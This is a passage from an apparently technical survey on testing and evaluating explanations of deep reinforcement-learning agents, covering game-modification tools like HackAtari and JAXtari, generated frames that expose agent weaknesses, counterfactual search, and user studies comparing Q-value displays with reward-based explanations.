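An agent that relies on the opponent could pass the forced-action test perfectly, because in ordinary Pong moving down would lose the ball and the Q-value would be right. Only separating the ball from the opponent would show that the agent didn't arrive at that value by seeing the ball coming.

Changing the game can also shift an agent's Q-values simply because the new frames are unfamiliar. A useful control is an equally unusual change that shouldn't matter according to the explanation, such as altering the displayed score. If the Q-values change just as much, the first result is weak evidence about the ball's role.

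Another control checks whether the changed game is harder. Witty and colleagues trained new agents on their altered versions of Amidar. Agents trained with some lines already marked as travelled earned 77% of the usual reward, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%. So the original agent's much larger losses weren't mainly due to the altered games being harder.

### Generating frames with extreme Q-values

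Testing requires some idea of where an agent might be wrong. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal look for possible mistakes by generating frames that produce extreme Q-values.

They first train a second network, the generator, on 10,000 frames of the agent's play. It compresses each frame into a 100-dimensional code, then rebuilds the frame from that code. They train it to rebuild the high-saliency parts accurately and to produce pictures that lead the agent to nearly the same outputs as the originals. Without this emphasis, the generator tends to lose small but important objects, such as the ball in Pong.

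The program then adjusts the code, step by step, until the picture meets a chosen goal. The goal might be a high Q-value for one action, or a frame in which even the best action is bad. For the latter, the program lowers a smoothed version of the highest Q-value:

soft maximum = Σ qᵢ·exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the Q-value of action i, and a larger β brings the result closer to the true maximum. The smoothing lets every action influence the search, whereas a plain maximum would depend only on the highest Q-value.

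In Seaquest, the researchers generated frames with high Q-values for each action. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, and such frames appeared for every action, even though "up" is the only sensible choice at that point. The researchers concluded that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air. They then let it play several games and found that it died mainly from running out of oxygen, not from hitting enemies. Their conclusion is the remaining one of the three tested claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey.

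The games confirm the weakness but not its cause. The agent's discount factor was 0.95, so at 15 decisions a second, a reward or penalty five seconds away had only 2% of its full weight. The agent may have recognised low oxygen but discounted the danger until it was too late. Setting the oxygen gauge to different levels in one saved frame would show at what level, if any, the Q-value of "up" responds.

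Rupprecht and colleagues also tested an actor-critic agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. They generated 16 scenes in which the agent expected a low return. The scenes included other cars and traffic lights but no pedestrian about to be hit. Sixteen pictures are weak evidence of a blind spot, so the researchers added pedestrians to the simulator who crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

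Generated frames can mislead an agent. The researchers tested this by having agents play while seeing only rebuilt frames. In Pong the average score stayed at 14, but in Q\*bert it fell from 64 to 31. A strange Q-value for a generated Q\*bert frame may therefore be caused by the generator, so it's safer to recreate the situation in the game before drawing a conclusion.

### Searching for the smallest change that matters

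Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search systematically around a single decision. Their method, published in December 2025, describes a situation as a list of facts, such as the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two situations is:

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + (number of categories that differ)

The sum covers numerical facts such as coordinates. Starting from the original situation, the program tries every situation one step away, then continues outwards from those in which the agent's action stays the same. The connected set of situations with the same action is called the robustness region. The closest situations with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals.

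For a fully trained DQN in the taxi game, the decision to pick up a passenger had a region of three situations, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square changed the action, as it should. A decision to drive south had a region of 125 situations, a quarter of the game. Halfway through training, the agent had wrongly driven north in that situation, and the region contained no others. A small region can therefore mean either precision or confusion, depending on what the action requires.

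In Pong, a search like this could find how far the ball must move before "up" is no longer the best action. But the method uses only the agent's chosen action, so a switch between two actions rated 0.01 apart counts the same as one between actions rated 1.6 apart. Anyone using it with a heatmap should therefore record the Q-values at each step too. Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on the taxi game and a small navigation game. An Atari game has far more situations, and raw pixels would be poor facts to vary. For large games, they suggest a shorter version that stops once it has found the nearest situations in which the agent's action changes.

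### Tools for changing Atari games

The original Atari games come without source code, so *HackAtari* (2024) changes them by overwriting their memory while they run. To make Pong's opponent stand still, the program monitors the memory cell for the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, writes the opponent's previous position back into memory. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50, so a researcher who edits one should check what happens to the other.

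By 2025, HackAtari included more than 224 variations across over 33 games. Existing Atari agents can play them without retraining, so HackAtari is well suited to testing a heatmap of a trained agent. However, it can only alter what the game keeps in memory, so it cannot change the ladders in Kangaroo, for instance.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting more than 45 games from scratch. Researchers can move the ladders, change enemy speeds or edit the game's state between any two steps. The games also run fast enough that one graphics processor can train an agent from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour. However, agents don't transfer directly between the original games and the rewritten ones, because even small differences in the software can disrupt their play. Testing an explanation in the rewritten games therefore means training a new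 agent, and the result applies to that agent rather than the original one. The published experiments used PPO, so a study of Q-values would also need a different training algorithm.

The differentiable console from Maier and colleagues runs the original game programs. One of its two versions is also called Jaxtari, but it is separate software.

Building it showed that a game can run differently each time even with a fixed random seed, which matters for forced-action tests. In the reference program, one game's demonstration mode took random numbers from memory that the program filled according to the clock, so the screen differed from run to run. Before comparing a forced action with the agent's own choice, a researcher should therefore run the unchanged game twice and check that the runs match.

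The console also shows how a gradient can give a wrong answer about a system whose workings are known. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero, as if the joystick had no effect. This happened because the cannon's position is a whole number, and the gradient can't pass through the jump from one number to the next. After the researchers smoothed that jump, the gradient highlighted the edges of the cannon, and the reverse calculation correctly gave opposite signs for left and right and zero for up and down.

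Someone using this console could trace exactly how changing the ball's position in memory alters the pixels in Pong, but they couldn't use it to find out why the agent's network outputs a Q-value of −0.9 for those pixels.

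## Whether these displays help people understand an agent

So far, experiments offer little evidence that seeing Q-values helps people who are new to AI understand an agent. Short explanations that name the rewards behind a decision have worked better. None of the experiments described here tested an action-by-frame heatmap, though. One used a spatial value map, and the others used average values, reward bars or charts of scores.

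Researchers test understanding in several ways. They ask people to predict the agent's next move, describe how it decides, or rank several agents by skill. They also ask whether people liked the explanation, but those ratings may not match how well people do on the other tasks.

### Predicting the next move

Alabdulkarim and colleagues, who developed the influence predictors described earlier, recruited 81 people for an online test lasting about ten minutes. An agent had to cross a room to a green square, and participants predicted whether it would go up or down. Some coloured shapes in the room were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers rigged the first round so that the program waited for each person's prediction, then chose which shape was dangerous to make that prediction wrong. The same shape stayed dangerous in the two later rounds, and only those rounds counted.

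After each round, everyone saw the right answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. One group saw a heatmap of the room, with each position coloured by the agent's highest value there. Another saw the average Q-value along each route, such as 9.85 for up and 9.69 for down. A third read a sentence based on the influence predictors, such as the earlier example about dangerous blue obstacles, in which going up "feels safer".

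| Explanation | Both predictions right | Found it useful | Found it not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence naming the source of reward | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% | 0% |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% | 38% |
| Value heatmap | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% | 37% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | – | – |

The people who read explanations in sentences did significantly better than those who got no explanation. Their lead over the heatmap and Q-value groups was not statistically significant. The heatmap group had one more person with two correct predictions than the group without an explanation, but the groups were too small for this to show whether heatmaps help.

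The test also favoured the sentences. Each new round had a different layout, so people needed to remember which shape was dangerous, and the sentence told them directly. The heatmap covered only the layout they had just seen, and they had to work out that the low values surrounded the blue squares. The sentences were also the only explanations that used words rather than colours or numbers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the content from that of the format.

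The numbers were hard to interpret. Reaching the green square earned at most 1 point and ended the game, so values near 10 can't be expected returns on that scale. Alabdulkarim and colleagues told participants only that a higher value meant a more favourable position or path. The values of the two routes in the example differ by less than 2%, and the display didn't show whether that was a large difference.

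In a second experiment, 96 people followed an agent called Jade in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game. To stop people from relying on their knowledge of Minecraft, the researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones, so zombies looked like ducks and trees like rocks. One group saw the values of two options, such as 6.99 for getting wood from a sparse forest and 5.59 for getting it from a dense one. A second group read which rewards would become important after each choice, such as building a table or avoiding zombies. The third group got no explanation.

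In the group that read about rewards, the share of people who predicted correctly rose from 41% before seeing an explanation to 72% on a new question afterwards. It stayed at 28% in the group that saw values and fell from 38% to 34% in the group without an explanation. This time the advantage of the reward explanations was statistically significant. They also helped people rank the influences on the agent correctly.

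This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, but the questions again suited the reward explanations, because the correct answer was always the strongest influence on the agent and the explanations listed the strongest influences. The two values could explain the choice Jade had just made but contained no information about what the agent would do next.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues left a heatmap out of the Crafter experiment because the agent may have to cross the same places several times to complete its task. A forest might have a high value while the agent needs wood and a low one afterwards.

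### When predictions depend on the situation

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of the experiment with the strategy game in which the agent attacks one of four quadrants. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither.

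All participants followed the same 14 decisions. They predicted each target before the program revealed the agent's move and the explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions. No group did best throughout or clearly improved with practice.

Results varied widely between decisions. When the map contained only one enemy, most people predicted correctly no matter what they had been shown. In two other decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

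The reward bars seemed to help people predict what the agent would do when an enemy tank was on the map. Many people expected it to attack the tank to protect a friendly city, but it ignored tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack. None of its six kinds of reward was for destroying a tank, and people who had seen the bars were more likely to predict that it would ignore the tank. But only three of the decisions involved enemy tanks, and the researchers identified the pattern after seeing the results.

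Scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong loses information, because some wrong answers are much closer than others. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* proposes giving partial credit based on the agent's own values:

loss in value = Q(agent's action) − Q(predicted action)

loss in rank = number of places the predicted action is below the agent's action

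The first decision in the strategy game shows the difference:

| Predicted action | Q-value | Simple score | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Second-best | −28 | Wrong | 1 | 59 |
| Third-best | −284 | Wrong | 2 | 315 |
| Fourth-best | −313 | Wrong | 3 | 344 |

Someone who predicts the second-best action has probably understood more than someone who predicts the third-best, and the loss in value reflects this. These scores measure how well people understand the agent's preferences, even if its value estimates are wrong.

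When the researchers rescored the strategy-game data this way, they still found no significant difference between the four groups (p = .59 for rank and p = .87 for value). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. So the explanations probably didn't have a large benefit that the simple scoring missed.

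They also ran a new experiment with 86 people, using the game like tic-tac-toe on 36 squares. Eight groups saw different combinations of three displays, from none to all three. Two of the displays were Scores Through Time and Scores On-the-Board, described earlier. The third, Scores Best-to-Worst, plots the scores of all the squares as a curve from highest to lowest.

These displays, from Dodge, Anderson and colleagues' *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (2022), plot scores as heights. They use colour mainly to mark the agent and to distinguish recent scores from older ones, and none of them colours the board by score. The results are therefore about charts of action values, not heatmaps.

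The participants made four predictions. Ten people got the first exactly right, three got the second, three got the third, and 80 got the fourth, in which the agent could win immediately. Scoring the answers with partial credit gave one significant result, on the first prediction (p = .042). People who saw Scores On-the-Board together with Scores Best-to-Worst chose squares an average of 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no display.

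People who saw all three displays were only 6.8 places off, and those who saw a single display were between 5.1 and 7.2 places off, so we can't conclude that two displays were too many. With only about 11 people per group and several comparisons, the one significant result may well be a fluke.

### Describing the agent and finding its faults

After the 14 decisions in the strategy game, participants described in writing how the agent worked. Anderson and colleagues gave a quarter of the marks for each of four main ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer points and subtracted a little for mistakes.

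People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = .005). Neither explanation produced a significant improvement on its own. When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen bars did significantly better than those who hadn't (p = .012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086).

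The bars also affected what people noticed. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. But the tutorial had described the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, which may have given these people part of the answer. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, but the evidence is weak. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants.

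Only eight of the newcomers who saw the bars, about one in eight, noticed that the agent expected to harm its friends. Someone who knew what to look for could have found this fault.

Dodge and colleagues instead asked ten people to rank six agents from best to worst at the 36-square game. The researchers trained one agent and made five damaged copies by adding random noise to one layer of each copy's network. They established the true ranking by having every pair of agents play 1,000 games. The original agent won 98% of its games against a player that made random moves, and the worst copy won 48%.

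Participants had up to two hours and chose which games to watch and which displays to use. Two ranked all six agents correctly, which a random guess would do 1 time in 720. Most people had more trouble ranking the middle agents than the best and worst.

This doesn't show that the displays helped, because participants also saw who won each game and no comparison group worked without the displays. Both people with perfect rankings were among the four who watched many games and spent little time on each. Those four placed 4.25 agents correctly on average, while the five who studied fewer games more closely placed 2. The four often wrote that nothing in the displays had helped them.

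The displays led some people to more specific findings. One participant noticed that an agent kept giving low scores to obvious defensive moves, which the result of a game wouldn't have revealed. Another initially thought a steep Scores Best-to-Worst curve meant a good agent, but rejected the idea after comparing the curves over several moves. People who see a display for only one or two frames could keep such a misunderstanding.

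### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In the first of the two experiments by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, the group that performed better also liked its explanations more. On a five-point scale for understandability, people rated the sentences 4.38, the average Q-values 3.28 and the heatmap 3.0. One person called the heatmap "confusing and unclear". However, the sentences did not get the highest rating for helping people judge when to trust the agent.

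Finding an explanation useful doesn't show that someone has learned anything from it. Almost half the people who saw average Q-values found them useful, though their predictions were not much better than those of people given no explanation. Across the groups, 89% of the people who called their explanation useful had got both predictions right. They gave that opinion after seeing the right answers, so their success may have influenced it.

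The reasons people gave for their predictions are a better clue. In the group that read sentences, 71% used the kinds of information the explanation contained, such as the dangerous objects, compared with 21% in the heatmap group and 28% in the group shown average Q-values. Most people in those two groups relied on other information, especially what the agent had done before, much as people with no explanation did.

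In Crafter, the people who read about rewards predicted far better than the others, but their satisfaction ratings differed significantly only on whether the explanation had enough detail. One of them answered every question correctly and still said that Jade's motivation made no sense. People can learn which reward will affect the next decision without knowing what the whole game is about.

Some participants made up stories to explain what they saw. One suggested that the grey ducks were evil robots, and another, who had received no explanation, decided that Jade was trying to escape from a cave. The researchers had heavily disguised the game, which encouraged such guesses. People watching an ordinary game may invent more plausible motives, which are harder to recognise as inventions.

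### The cost of showing more

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave the best descriptions in the strategy game, but this display also took the most effort. It had 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps, or 120 maps in total for a choice between four actions. Anderson and colleagues found that people who saw reward bars, with or without maps, reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps.

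Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. Anderson and colleagues found that people who saw both bars and maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. The group with both also needed more time than the researchers had estimated by adding the extra time people spent on bars alone to the extra time they spent on maps alone.

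At three of the 14 decisions, participants who saw both explanations made the worst predictions, and those who saw none made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friend and enemy, and the targets' health, and chose the wrong quadrant.

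People who saw both explanations could look at four rows of saliency maps, while those who saw only saliency maps had one. Some of the extra effort may therefore come from the additional maps rather than from having two kinds of explanation.

Reward bars also drew attention away from the game. When people explained their predictions, those who had seen only the bars mentioned the current map significantly less often than the other groups. Many predicted the action by imagining which bars would appear next, but this didn't clearly improve their accuracy. A large panel of values beside a video could also distract viewers, who might follow the colours and miss the enemy that made them change.

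### Choosing a display for its readers

For people new to AI, a good starting point is a sentence that explains one choice by naming the rewards that made the difference. The short Pac-Man explanation in the section on splitting Q-values is an example. It also avoids wording such as "feels safer", which suggests the agent has feelings.

If the display has to show values, newcomers need a reference point, because a Q-value of 9.85 means little by itself. The caption could explain that a difference of 1 is worth one point, if that is true for the agent, and mark differences too small to noticeably affect the score.

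Researchers who are debugging an agent need more detail, including all the actions, the separate rewards and the raw numbers. The evidence for this comes from individual cases, not experiments with users. Rosynski and colleagues found errors in their code by comparing saliency maps, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found penalties with impossible positive values. Both groups knew how their agents had been trained and which values made sense. Most participants in the experiments described here lacked that knowledge, so the results can't show how much a detailed display helps a specialist. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* also notes that its participants had little incentive to be thorough, because their pay didn't depend on their answers, whereas someone assessing an agent for work has more.

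Anderson and colleagues recommend showing explanations on request. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so extra information could only have distracted most of them. People also differ in what they want to see, and no display was the clear favourite in the ranking study by Dodge and colleagues. Two people used almost nothing but Scores Through Time, which one of them compared to the charts of winning chances used in sports. Five others stayed with one display for at least ten minutes before moving to another, and two switched back and forth rapidly.

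A sensible layout would therefore show the game, the chosen action and one rejected alternative, and let people click to see the full grid and any saliency maps. This is a reasonable guess, since none of these experiments compared explanations on request with explanations that were always visible. People won't ask about a fault they don't suspect, so warnings should appear without a request, for example when the Q-values are much higher than the returns that followed.

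Researchers can test such a display by having one group use it while another watches only the game. Both groups should then predict the agent's moves in new situations, some easy and some hard, with partial credit for near misses. Researchers should also record how long people take and ask separately whether they liked the display.

The test needs enough people to detect a realistic benefit. In the room experiment, 63% of the heatmap group got both predictions right, compared with 55% of the group without an explanation. If that 8-percentage-point difference were real, a study would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
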